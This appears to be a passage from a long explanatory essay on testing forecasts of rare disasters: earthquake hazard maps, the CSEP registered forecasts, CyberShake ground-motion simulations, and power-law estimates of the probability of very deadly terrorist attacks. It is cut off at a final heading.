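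*Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps* (Brooks, Stein and Spencer, 2016) used the Japanese record to run the test against simple alternatives that the critics had asked for. It compared the national maps with a uniform map and with maps whose values had been shuffled between places. The uniform and shuffled maps better predicted the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value, but the national maps more closely matched the strongest shaking at each site. The national maps therefore contained useful information about where shaking would be strong, even though the overall level of shaking they predicted fitted the record badly.

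Most of the apparent exaggeration seems to come from how researchers compare the models with recorded shaking. Hazard models predict acceleration or velocity, which researchers must convert into intensity. The usual conversion equations work well for average shaking in an earthquake but give intensities that are too high for above-average shaking, which contributes most to the hazard at long return periods. *Why Seismic Hazard Models Appear to Overpredict Historical Shaking Observations* (2024) puts the error at up to one intensity unit.

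Correcting the conversion in California reduced the gap between expected and observed shares by 40–70%. Leaving out small earthquakes that the historical record misses reduced it by another 10–15%, and using the median hazard instead of the mean reduced it by about 10%. If these effects add up, they explain between 60% and 95% of the gap, although allowing for local soils widens it again by up to 10%. Salditch and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic fault in hazard modelling. That is a fair reading, but a moderate fault could still explain part of the remaining gap.

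Tests that use instrument recordings avoid the conversion. Mak and Schorlemmer's *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions* checks four editions of the US maps against shaking since 2000, most of which occurred after the maps were made. In California, peak acceleration was generally consistent with the maps, but the forecasts of slower shaking, which matters more for tall buildings, seemed too high. This supports the view that conversion caused much of the earlier discrepancy, though the short record mainly tests weak and frequent shaking.

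In *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023) tested Italy's official map, a proposed new map that had stalled in a long approval process, and a European model. They used 143 stations that had recorded between 1973 and 2019. To allow for earthquakes that shake many stations at once, they simulated 500,000 fifty-year histories under each model, with correlated shaking and occasional missed recordings, and counted the exceedances in each history. A map failed if the real count fell among the least likely 5% of simulated counts. They ran the test for each of three measures of shaking.

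| Return period | Official map: observed count of peak acceleration exceedances | Acceptable range | Tests failed, all three maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 | 76–140 | 8 of 9 |
| 475 years | 8 | 4–19 | 1 of 9 |
| 975 years | 4 | 1–11 | 1 of 9 |
| 2,475 years | 2 | 0–5 | 0 of 9 |

The simulations show that correlation between stations can greatly reduce the information in their records. About 110 exceedances of the 50-year level would be expected, and if they were independent, the count would usually fall between 90 and 130. With correlation, the acceptable range for slow shaking on the proposed map was 45 to 201, nearly four times as wide. Since the relative width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 143 stations provided about as much information as ten independent ones.

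All three maps overpredicted frequent shaking. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that gaps in the recordings and the way modellers remove aftershocks from earthquake catalogues may be partly responsible. The maps' passes at long return periods are much less informative. At 2,475 years, every acceptable range started at zero, so no map could have failed by overpredicting the hazard. The test also could not settle the Italian dispute, because it barely distinguished between the maps, even though their values for a single city could differ by more than 35%.

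### Hazard-map tests from 2025 and 2026

Manea, Danciu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania*, used up to 322 years of shaking in 12 cities. They converted historical intensities to acceleration, used instrument recordings instead where they could, and counted how often shaking exceeded 0.1 g and 0.2 g. The counts were broadly consistent with the model, though the researchers advise caution. Shaking in Bucharest had exceeded 0.2 g five times, and the model gave about a 10% chance of that many or more. But eight of the cities had exceeded 0.2 g only once, and most of the 58 earthquakes came from the same deep source, so many of the observations overlap.

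Calderon and Baker (2026), in *Observed ground motions that exceeded design response spectra*, compared 15,111 recordings from the western United States with levels used in current design. Forty-two exceeded the 2,475-year level for at least one type of building motion, all of them within 50 km of the fault rupture. These recordings show that the ground can shake that hard, which some engineers doubt. They do not show whether the mapped rates are right. Dividing 42 by 15,111 would not test those rates, because the sample consists of earthquake recordings rather than years of observation at each site.

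Researchers can also test one part of a hazard model. *Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (2026) examines the assumption that some faults produce more large earthquakes than expected from the number of small ones. The 2023 US national model contains this pattern. In some western regions, 93 years of earthquakes fell outside the model's confidence bounds. This finding is more specific than a poor overall score because modellers can see which assumption to re-examine.

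### Forecasts registered in advance

Most of these tests compare a finished map with old data. Mapmakers may have used some of the same earthquakes to build the map, and evaluators can choose the record, the threshold and the score after seeing what happened. For example, Japan's mapmakers raised the hazard along the east coast after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, so that earthquake cannot count as a successful prediction for the revised map.

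Registering a forecast before the events removes much of this freedom. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted with 95% confidence that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, before 1993. An earthquake of that size struck there in 2004. Nobody could change the deadline unnoticed, but a review committee disputed that the experiment had failed, and seismologists still disagreed about whether the late earthquake was the predicted one.

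The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of researchers, applies this idea to whole models. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) describe its California experiment in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. Modellers gave their code to a testing centre, which ran it every day without them, and they could not adjust their parameters during the experiment. Each forecast used only earthquakes from before that day to give the expected number of earthquakes in each grid cell, by magnitude.

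Seismologists also use pseudo-prospective testing, in which they run a model on past data but give it only what was available before each forecast. The model's developers, however, may already know about the later earthquakes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes this method as a bridge between retrospective and prospective tests. One such test, *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (2026), found that a newer California model beat CSEP's registered forecasts in most periods, but not always during swarms, which are clusters without one dominant earthquake.

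*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the registered forecasts. Between 2007 and 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. About 71% of the 21 models in the main analysis were consistent with where the earthquakes struck.

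The number of models that passed depended on the statistical test used to compare forecast and observed earthquake counts. One model forecast 678 earthquakes during its period of operation, and 579 occurred. Under a Poisson distribution, which assumes that earthquakes occur independently, the count should have fallen between about 627 and 729, so the model failed. Only two of the 21 models passed this test. Twenty passed under a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation that clustering causes.

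The second distribution is more realistic because earthquakes cluster, but its wider ranges make the test easier to pass. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reported in preprint that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, while the published abstract reports about 95%. Both used the same 597 earthquakes. Registering the forecasts did not fix how researchers would judge them. A stricter experiment would also register the test and the pass mark.

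The models did best after a large earthquake. In the two weeks after most of the major sequences began, over 80% of the models were consistent with the daily earthquake counts. But every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when the four largest sequences started. After the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, their forecasts stayed too low for two more days.

Daily forecasts of small earthquakes can be tested within a decade because small earthquakes are so frequent. Salditch and colleagues consider the same approach impractical for hazard maps, because large earthquakes are too rare in any one area. The CSEP scores provide only limited evidence about large earthquakes. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so among 597 earthquakes, fewer than one would be expected to reach magnitude 7, and one did. SCEC's *Potency-weighted scoring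 metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) points out that most of the scores give every earthquake nearly equal weight, although the few largest matter most in practice. A model could therefore score well on hundreds of small earthquakes and still be badly wrong about how often a destructive one occurs.

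## Simulated earthquakes where strong-motion records are missing

Seismologists have few recordings from close to large earthquakes, where shaking does the most damage. Goulet, Abrahamson and colleagues (2015) point out in *The SCEC Broadband Platform Validation Exercise* that the number of recordings has grown exponentially, but those from within 10–20 km of earthquakes above magnitude 7 are still scarce. Such earthquakes are rare, and only instruments already near the fault can record the strongest shaking. The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake of 1994 in Los Angeles produced 124 recordings within 200 km, compared with 14 for the magnitude 7.5 Kocaeli earthquake of 1999 in Turkey.

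Hazard analysts need estimates for these conditions anyway, and ground-motion models supply them by extrapolation. Developers fit a formula mostly to recordings of smaller or more distant earthquakes, and where the recordings run out they rely on the formula's shape. Suppose two models both predict that a large earthquake will cause a peak acceleration, in g, of

6 / √(R² + h²),

where R is the distance from the fault in kilometres and h is a constant that limits the shaking close to it.

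| Distance from the fault | Model with h = 5 | Model with h = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.12 g | 0.12 g |
| 20 km | 0.29 g | 0.27 g |
| 2 km | 1.11 g | 0.59 g |

It would be hard to tell the two models apart using recordings from 20 km or more, because shaking at a given distance often differs from the median by a factor of about 1.8. Yet at 2 km, one model predicts almost twice as much shaking as the other.

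Seismologists can also simulate earthquakes where strong-motion records are missing. They calculate how waves spread from a slipping fault through the crust, using physical laws that apply to both large and small earthquakes. They can include effects that recordings seldom capture, such as directivity, the build-up of waves in the direction a rupture travels.

### From a list of ruptures to a hazard curve

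CyberShake is SCEC's simulation system for seismic hazard. In *CyberShake*, Graves, Jordan and colleagues (2011) took every rupture within 200 km of a site from a published earthquake forecast for California. The forecast gives each rupture's location, size and yearly rate, but not how the fault will slip. So a program called a rupture generator made many variations of each rupture, with different starting points and patterns of slip, for a total of about 415,000 variations per site.

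The next step is to simulate waves travelling through a velocity model, a three-dimensional map of how fast seismic waves move through the crust. Simulating hundreds of thousands of earthquakes separately would take far too long, so CyberShake uses reciprocity, the principle that a push at point A moves the ground at point B just as the same push at B would move the ground at A. Callaghan, Maechling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using open-science workflow tools to produce SCEC CyberShake physics-based probabilistic seismic hazard* that two large simulations per site are therefore enough. These simulations relate slip anywhere on the faults to shaking at the site, and a much quicker calculation then gives the seismogram for each variation.

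The last step is to calculate the hazard curve. Suppose a rupture has a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000, and 12 of its 100 equally likely variations shake the site harder than 0.6 g. The rupture then adds 0.12 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 8,300 per year, to the rate of exceeding 0.6 g. Standard PSHA uses the same calculation but takes the 12% from a ground-motion model, which is the only part of the analysis that CyberShake replaces. If the forecast gives a rupture twice its true rate, both methods will double that rupture's contribution to the hazard.

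### Physics below 1 Hz and random shaking above it

CyberShake calculates waves from physics only up to a frequency of about 1 Hz, or one cycle per second. Callaghan, Goulet and colleagues (2022), in *Verification and Validation of the Broadband CyberShake Platform Using Observations*, write that the computation required is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency, so reaching 10 Hz would take 10,000 times as much computation, as well as additional physics.

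Low buildings respond mainly to faster shaking than the physics-based simulation covers, so modellers use a second program to generate random high-frequency shaking with a realistic strength and duration. They join the two parts at around 1 Hz. The result covers frequencies up to about 25 Hz, but most of the shaking that matters for a low building comes from the random part.

The supplement comes from the Broadband Platform, SCEC's other simulation system. It simulates one earthquake at a time, usually models the crust as flat layers, and can run on a laptop.

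### Agreement between codes

The modellers verified CyberShake by giving it the same flat-layered crust as the Broadband Platform and comparing the results. Callaghan, Goulet and colleagues (2022), in *Verification and validation of the broadband CyberShake platform using observations*, report close agreement across many sites and versions of each earthquake. Below 1 Hz the two systems solve the wave equations by different methods, so a programming error in one would probably have made their results differ. Above 1 Hz they share the same modules, so agreement shows only that the modellers connected the modules correctly.

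Verification missed an error in the southern California study that began in December 2022. The rupture generator has a setting for rise time, which is how long each part of the fault takes to slip. The team meant to raise this setting from 1.6 to 2.3, but SCEC's *CyberShake Study 22.12* records that a bug left it at 1.6. The test results in SCEC's *Broadband CyberShake Validation* are labeled 2.3. Unless the same bug affected those tests, the team validated the model with a different rise-time setting from the one it used in the study.

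### Reproducing recorded earthquakes

The test of the Broadband Platform was unusually well designed. It used 12 earthquakes and up to 40 stations for each. Modellers could adjust their methods for a region but not for a single earthquake, and an independent operator ran a locked version of the code. Each method had to simulate 50 versions of every earthquake. Goulet and colleagues wanted to avoid circularity. Seismologists often infer a past earthquake's slip from its recordings, so a simulation that starts from that slip already uses the data it is tested against.

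A seven-member panel judged the results. In *Validation of the SCEC Broadband Platform V14.3 Simulation Methods*, Dreger, Beroza and colleagues scored each case by averaging the absolute value of the mean error and the mean absolute error, both on a logarithmic scale. The mean error alone would be misleading, because a method that gave twice the recorded shaking at half the stations and half the recorded shaking at the rest would have a mean error of zero. Such a method would still just pass under the combined score, using thresholds that the panel called subjective.

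| Distance from the fault | Pass (score within a factor of about 1.4) | In between | Fail (score above a factor of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 km | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| 5–20 km | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 20–70 km | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Over 70 km | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The methods failed most often within 5 km of the fault, where engineers most need them. Few stations recorded shaking that close. Empirical ground-motion models also performed poorly there, and the simulations did at least as well as them in 51% of cases. The panel accepted four methods for estimating median shaking in California and similar regions, for earthquakes between magnitude 5.4 and 7.2 and periods (the time one cycle takes) up to 3 seconds.

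This was the second round. Earlier versions of the methods had failed the panel's check on how shaking weakens with distance, while the revised versions did well. The organisers had added some moderate earthquakes between rounds, but the modellers had already seen the other earthquakes.

Tests of CyberShake have included simulations of the Northridge and La Habra earthquakes. Modellers keep the past earthquake's magnitude and starting point, vary the slip to create 64 versions, and compare the simulated shaking with recordings from about 40 stations. In *Validation for CyberShake in Northern California*, Callaghan, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain that they want the recorded shaking to fall within the simulated range and do not expect to reproduce the earthquake exactly.

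That is a sensible aim but an easy test. If the simulations were right, an earthquake's average shaking would fall outside the range of 64 versions only about 3% of the time, and simulations that varied far too much would fail even less often. The average error over all 64 versions is more informative than the fit of the best one, which the modellers also show. The best version usually fits well, but nobody could have picked it before the earthquake. For the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, Callaghan, Meng and colleagues found less bias in CyberShake than in either the empirical models or simulations with a flat-layered crust (*CyberShake Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Model for Northern California*, 2026).

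### Buildings and bridges

Two ground motions with the same peak acceleration can affect a building differently, so engineers also feed simulated and recorded shaking into computer models of structures. *Findings from a decade of ground motion simulation validation research* (Rezaeian, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reviews such tests. In one, simulated and recorded motions produced no significant difference in collapse risk for two tall buildings once the researchers had matched the motions in duration and in strength at each period. In another, a five-storey building responded similarly on average to both kinds of motion, but the simulated shaking was too strong in one direction relative to the other.

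Matching the motions by strength first is reasonable because engineers scale motions to a target strength before using them in design. However, the test then shows only that simulated shaking of a given strength affects a building realistically. The simulation could still predict the wrong strength for a particular earthquake.

Fayaz, Azar and colleagues (2021) avoided this matching in *Methodology for Validation of Simulated Ground Motions for Seismic Response Assessment*. They compared CyberShake motions with 288 recordings from eight earthquakes in southern California and examined how a bridge's response changed with magnitude, distance and ground conditions. CyberShake was good enough to estimate the bridge's median response, but its basin and local ground effects differed from those in the recordings.

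The agreement is weaker for rarer shaking. Fayaz, Rezaeian and Zareian (2021), in *Evaluation of simulated ground motions using probabilistic seismic demand analysis*, subjected four bridge designs to 200,000 simulated years of earthquakes at five sites. The results were similar to those from conventional methods at short return periods, but at long return periods the simulations gave smaller responses for stiff bridges and larger responses for flexible ones. Both methods extrapolate at long return periods, so the comparison cannot show which is right.

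### Higher than the empirical models, then in agreement

Meng, Goulet and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of nonergodic ground-motion components from CyberShake and NGA-West2 datasets in California*, analysed four earlier sets of CyberShake simulations. The overall variability was realistic, but median shaking tended to be too high compared with the empirical models. Meng and colleagues attributed the excess to ruptures that slipped too uniformly, velocity models that lacked detail near the surface, and strong reflections at sharp boundaries underground.

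For the 2022 study, the team used a new rupture generator that made ruptures less smooth and coherent. They also corrected wave speeds near the surface, which had been too high outside the sedimentary basins. At one site, this lowered the surface speed from about 2,500 to 400 metres per second (Callaghan, 2023, *SCEC CyberShake Study 22.12 Methods, Results, and Plans*).

Meng (2025) reports in *Validation of Two New CyberShake Studies in California* that, with these changes, the study's median shaking agreed well with the empirical models at periods of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. The 2024 study of northern California included the same kinds of changes, but its medians were still significantly higher than the empirical models at 2 seconds and slightly higher at 5 seconds. Meng attributes this mainly to strong directivity, since the major faults there can all rupture towards the sites around San Francisco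 Bay.

The northern hazard map nevertheless shows slightly less hazard overall than the empirical models do. Meng compared medians for similar earthquakes and ground, whereas a hazard map also depends on the sites and faults in the region. Callaghan and colleagues think the hazard around the bay is lower because CyberShake does not represent the softest ground. By July 2026, *From Simulation to Validation* (Meng, Callaghan and colleagues) described both studies as in "general agreement" with the empirical models.

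### Validation or tuning

During CyberShake's history, modellers have reached agreement sometimes by correcting a mistake and sometimes by adjusting a model until it gave the expected answer.

The choice of rupture generator looks most like tuning. According to *CyberShake Study 22.12 Science Readiness Review* (Callaghan, 2023), the first version the team tried gave "larger-than-expected" shaking for earthquakes above magnitude 8 on the southern San Andreas fault. The team replaced it with one whose results were "in keeping with expectations". No instrument has recorded such an earthquake there, so the expectations must have come from other models, earlier simulations or judgment.

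The team had good reason to be suspicious. In one simulated magnitude 8.45 earthquake, shaking at a period of 3 seconds reached 5.1 g, which would make a simple structure with that period swing more than 11 metres from its resting position. But if modellers investigate only the results that look too high, they will tend to move the model closer to what they already believe.

The change near the surface is easier to defend because the team based it partly on a separate map of ground stiffness, so the better match wasn't the only evidence for it. The revisions raised the simulated shaking at some periods and lowered it at others. For shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, SCEC reports that the new study's average was 16% higher than its predecessor's at a period of 2 seconds and 12% lower at 10 seconds.

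A match reached by adjustment is weak evidence that a model is sound, because an unsound model might have reached it too. Suppose a sound model would match the empirical models after adjustment 90% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. If the model seemed equally likely to be sound or unsound beforehand, a match would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%. Suppose instead that a sound model would pass a new test without any adjustment 70% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability from 50% to 78%. The same reasoning applies to any simulation that its developers can adjust, including a simulated task for an AI system.

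The northern study was closer to a new test because it applied the revised method to a region with different faults and a different velocity model. The method only partly passed. The directivity explanation is plausible, but Meng proposed it after seeing the result. Callaghan and colleagues expect that a more varied velocity model may reduce the directivity, and they plan to calculate rupture speeds differently. If the next study agrees better, it will again be hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to better physics.

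The 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1, provided another partial test. SCEC simulated them with CyberShake only after the 2022 study had finished, so the comparison could not have influenced that study's settings, but the developers of the rupture generator could already have seen the recordings. For a cleaner test, researchers would freeze the code, set a pass mark and wait for the next large earthquake. They could also check properties that nobody had adjusted, such as how shaking at one site relates to shaking at another.

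The empirical models used to check simulations are also imperfect. *Earthquake ground-motion model attenuation adjustments for the San Francisco Bay area* (Nye, Parker and Baltay, 2026) reduced the bias of two of them by up to 0.5 and 0.6 natural log units, or factors of about 1.6 and 1.8, by adjusting them to the region. A simulation that matched the unadjusted models there could have reproduced their errors. Developers have also used simulations to fill gaps in empirical models, such as the effects of basins, so agreement on those effects may be partly circular.

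### Recommendations after a decade of testing

Rezaeian and colleagues, who led SCEC's validation group, found biases of 0.1 to 0.5 natural log units in past simulations, or factors of 1.1 to 1.6. They conclude that a simulation method should be called "validated" only for a stated use. A method can be unsuitable for hazard curves but good enough for testing a building design, or the other way round. After more than ten years, the group had not found one set of tests that covered every engineering use.

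The recommended approach for hazard analysis is to simulate earthquakes ranging from well-recorded moderate ones to the rare ones that control the hazard, and then to separate the errors by cause. Analysts first check whether the errors grow with magnitude, then with distance, then with the softness of the ground, and finally whether the simulated variation is realistic. These checks reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average.

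Some errors matter more for a group of buildings than for a single one. In one comparison, shaking at sites less than about 40 km apart was more alike in CyberShake simulations than in recorded earthquakes. An insurer that relied on these simulations and insured many properties in one city would overestimate how often they all suffer heavy damage together, even if the estimate for each property were right.

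Many engineers and regulators remain sceptical of simulated motions, partly because they remember problems in earlier versions. The main American design standard lets engineers add simulated motions when they have too few recordings. Rezaeian and colleagues want public databases of simulations to list the tests that each set has passed.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on the velocity models. Callaghan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberShake hazard with the MUSCAL velocity model*, reran the hazard calculations with a new statewide velocity model and found moderate changes that varied from site to site. These changes give some idea of how uncertain the earlier estimates were, which their agreement with empirical models did not show. The group plans a large study with the new model for 2027.

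### From moderate earthquakes to great ones

*SCEC's Physics-Based Seismic Hazard Modeling Platforms* (Callaghan, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 past earthquakes available for testing on the Broadband Platform, none above magnitude 7.2. In 2015 Goulet and colleagues planned to add Kocaeli and the magnitude 7.6 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, but neither is on the list. The magnitude 8.45 earthquake that troubled the CyberShake team would release about 75 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.2.

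Success with moderate earthquakes is good evidence for the velocity model and the wave calculations, because waves from a great earthquake would pass through the same crust. It is much weaker evidence about how a great earthquake ruptures. CyberShake's rupture generator uses rules to set how much each part of the fault slips and how fast the rupture spreads, rather than calculating the rupture's growth from physics, and nobody has recordings from a great San Andreas earthquake to check those rules.

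CyberShake's wave calculations are linear, so doubling the slip everywhere doubles the shaking. In very strong shaking, real soil and rock can deform permanently, and Callaghan warns that this can change the shaking a great deal. Recordings of weaker shaking cannot show how large the error would be, because the ground stays close to linear in them.

The simulations also cannot include a rupture that the forecast leaves out. Better wave calculations would not have corrected the mapmakers' mistaken assumption about fault segments at Tohoku. SCEC plans to use newer forecasts in which one earthquake can break several faults.

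Some of the 2022 study's sites had precariously balanced rocks. These rocks have survived great earthquakes that no instrument recorded, so they could reveal simulated shaking that is too strong.

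## Estimating mass-casualty attacks from the record of smaller ones

Seismologists can simulate great earthquakes because seismic waves obey known physical laws. No comparable laws are known for terrorism, so statisticians have tried to estimate the chance of a very deadly attack from the thousands of smaller ones, by measuring how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. Insurers' terrorism models instead start from possible targets and weapons.

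### Power laws and severity tails

The severity tail is the part of a distribution that describes the largest and rarest events. Severity here means the number of people killed. If attacks follow a power law, the probability that an attack kills exactly x people is proportional to x^(−α), where α is called the exponent. The pattern usually holds only above some threshold, x_min. Among attacks that reach the threshold, the share that kill at least x people is then about

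(x / x_min)^(1 − α).

With an exponent of 2.4, attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Analysts can measure this ratio in smaller, common attacks and use it to estimate the frequency of larger, rare ones. The table compares the formula with counts for 1968–2007 from Clauset (2013), *Challenges of forecasting with fat tailed data*.

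| Deaths | Recorded attacks | Power law with exponent 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 994 | 994 (starting point) |
| 100 or more | 37 | 40 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 | 1.6 |

The one attack in the last row is the destruction of the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001.

A power law with this exponent has no upper limit and infinite variance, so a few attacks account for much of the harm. Attacks that kill 100 or more people would make up 4% of attacks above the threshold but cause about 40% of the deaths.

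The computer scientists Aaron Clauset and Maxwell Young were the first to report this pattern, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*. They analysed 7,088 attacks from 1968 to 2004 that killed or injured at least one person, and estimated an exponent of 2.2 for deaths. They also found power laws for each type of weapon, and for attacks inside and outside the G7 group of rich countries. For deaths and injuries combined, the exponent was 1.7 in the G7 and 2.5 elsewhere, which means that a larger share of G7 attacks were very large, though attacks there were rarer. Clauset and Young argued that the worst attacks, which analysts had usually treated as outliers, belonged to the same pattern as the rest.

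### From 13,274 attacks to a probability

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the pattern to estimate the probability of an attack as deadly as the one in New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, recorded in a database begun by the research organisation RAND. They removed the New York attack before fitting any model, so that the estimate would be based only on the others. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500.

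Their algorithm first draws attacks at random from the record, with replacement, until it has a new data set of the original size. Some attacks appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The algorithm then tries different thresholds and keeps the one at which the fitted curve stays closest to the data. For the n attacks above that threshold, the exponent is approximately

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

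where x_i is the number of deaths in each attack. From the exponent and the number of attacks, the algorithm calculates the chance of at least one attack that kills 2,749 or more. It repeats all this 10,000 times and averages the results. The spread of the 10,000 results gives a 90% interval.

Since nobody knows the true shape of the tail, Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with two other distributions, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. Both eventually fall faster than a power law but can closely resemble one over the range of the data. Statistical tests could not distinguish the three, although Clauset and Young had earlier rejected the log-normal.

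| Distribution | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, threshold 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, threshold 10 | 11% | 6–17% |

They summarised this as a chance of 11–35% and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier, which they defined as an event with a chance below 1%. That range covers only the four central estimates. Including the intervals widens it to 6–67%, which still supports their conclusion about outliers but is too wide to set a premium.

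Removing the New York attack made little difference to the power law because the formula for the exponent uses logarithms. Putting the attack back lowers the exponent only from about 2.40 to 2.39 and, in a simple calculation, raises the chance from 32% to 33%. The hundreds of attacks that killed between 10 and 100 people largely determine the estimate. This keeps it stable, but also means that a poor fit among the few largest attacks has little effect on it.

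### Sensitivity to the exponent and the threshold

The simple calculation is easy to check. Clauset and Woodard counted 994 attacks with at least ten deaths. With an exponent of 2.4, the share of these that kill 2,749 or more is 274.9^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one is then

1 − e^(−994 × 0.000385) ≈ 32%,

which is also the figure in their paper. Rounding to 1,000 attacks hardly changes it, but small changes in the exponent do.

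| Exponent | Chance of an attack killing 2,749 or more | Chance of one killing 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 69% | 22% |
| 2.4 | 32% | 6% |
| 2.6 | 12% | 2% |

Lowering the exponent from 2.6 to 2.2 makes an attack as large as the one in New York six times more likely, and one that kills 10,000 about fourteen times more likely. The further analysts extrapolate, the more accurately they need to know the exponent. The paper estimates it at 2.4 ± 0.1, and that error alone allows a probability anywhere from 20% to 49%.

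An exponent of 2.2 is also quite possible. In 15% of the resampled data sets, the algorithm chose a threshold of four or five deaths instead of nine or ten, and the exponent averaged 2.21. A power law fitted to all deadly attacks, with no threshold, underestimates the chance, at 18%. It also implies that 4.0% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when 7.5% did.

The estimate also depends on how the attacks are grouped. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate power law for each type of weapon, the overall chance rose to 56%. For attacks in economically developed countries, it was 3% with a threshold set by the algorithm and 23% with the threshold fixed at ten. Using the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a larger collection at the University of Maryland with a broader definition of terrorism, they estimated 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

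### One mechanism or two

The journal's editors chose the paper for public discussion at a statistics conference. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) introduced the six comments that followed, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*.

Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard choice for extreme values. It includes the power law as a special case but can also have a lighter tail or an upper limit. They left out the New York attack as well.

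| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Chance of an attack killing 2,749 or more | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
| 50 | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
| 100 | 33 | about 0% | 0–0.2% |

With a high threshold, the 11 September attack becomes an outlier. Reich and Porter doubted that 853 attacks were comparable to it. They compared the problem with extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms cause most heavy rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes. Records of thunderstorms are therefore poor evidence about tropical storms.

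Mohler (2013) found a similar problem with explosives, which the paper gave the highest chance of such an attack of any weapon type, 37%. The fitted power law fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When he fitted a separate power law to attacks with more than 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. He also calculated that under the original model, with an exponent of 2.4, there is a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills 37,000 people or more. He doubted that a knife or gun attack could kill nearly that many. A single power law covering all weapons must therefore be wrong above some number of deaths, although that number may be well above 2,749.

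Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in their *Rejoinder* that flexible distributions can overfit when a high threshold leaves few attacks, which is a fair objection to an estimate based on 33 attacks. They also preferred the power law because it was the only candidate with published explanations of why it might arise. Clauset and Young had proposed that the attacks that happen can follow a power law if the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the attack while the chance of success falls exponentially. Other researchers assumed that terrorist groups randomly merge and break up. Saperstein (2010), in *A Comment on the Power Law Relation Between Frequency and Severity*, found a weakness in that model and proposed an extension to fix it. These explanations show that a power law is possible, but none has enough support to show that it continues beyond the data.

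The near-zero estimate should not reassure anyone either. An attack on this scale did happen, so if the other attacks imply that it was almost impossible, the most likely reason is that something different produced it. The smaller attacks would then be almost no help in predicting when it will happen again. The disagreement is about whether the small attacks are relevant evidence, and anyone who extrapolates from minor AI incidents to major ones would have to settle the same question.

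The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the resampling method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. The 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time in four of six tests, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One failure came from fixing the threshold in advance. In the other, the data did not follow an exact power law, and the algorithm tended to choose too low a threshold and estimate too heavy a tail.

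### Dependence and changing conditions

The algorithm treats the size of each attack as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Clauset and Woodard thought the good fit justified this assumption at a global scale. Schoenberg (2013) pointed out that sizes could follow a power law whether or not the attacks were independent. Earthquake sizes, for example, follow a similar law even though earthquakes cluster.

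For the same expected number of very large attacks, clustering lowers the chance of at least one. Suppose we expect 0.64 such attacks in a decade. The chance of at least one is 47% if they occur independently, but 27% if they always come in pairs. In their reply, Clauset and Woodard said that the method does not require independence and that a more detailed model could include correlations.

Changing conditions are harder to deal with. Gill (2013) noted that home-grown terrorism had declined in Western Europe while Chechen groups had become active in the east, and suggested that the two thresholds the algorithm tended to select might reflect two or more eras of terrorism. The databases also contain little information about cancelled or thwarted attacks, so the estimates assume that prevention will work about as well as it did in the past. Schoenberg added that people may change their behaviour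 because of a forecast, which is not a problem with earthquakes.

White (2013) illustrated the danger of extrapolating from history with the assassinations of American presidents. In 1864 no president had ever been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected none in the next 40 years. Three were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from those 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

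### The forecast for 2012–2021

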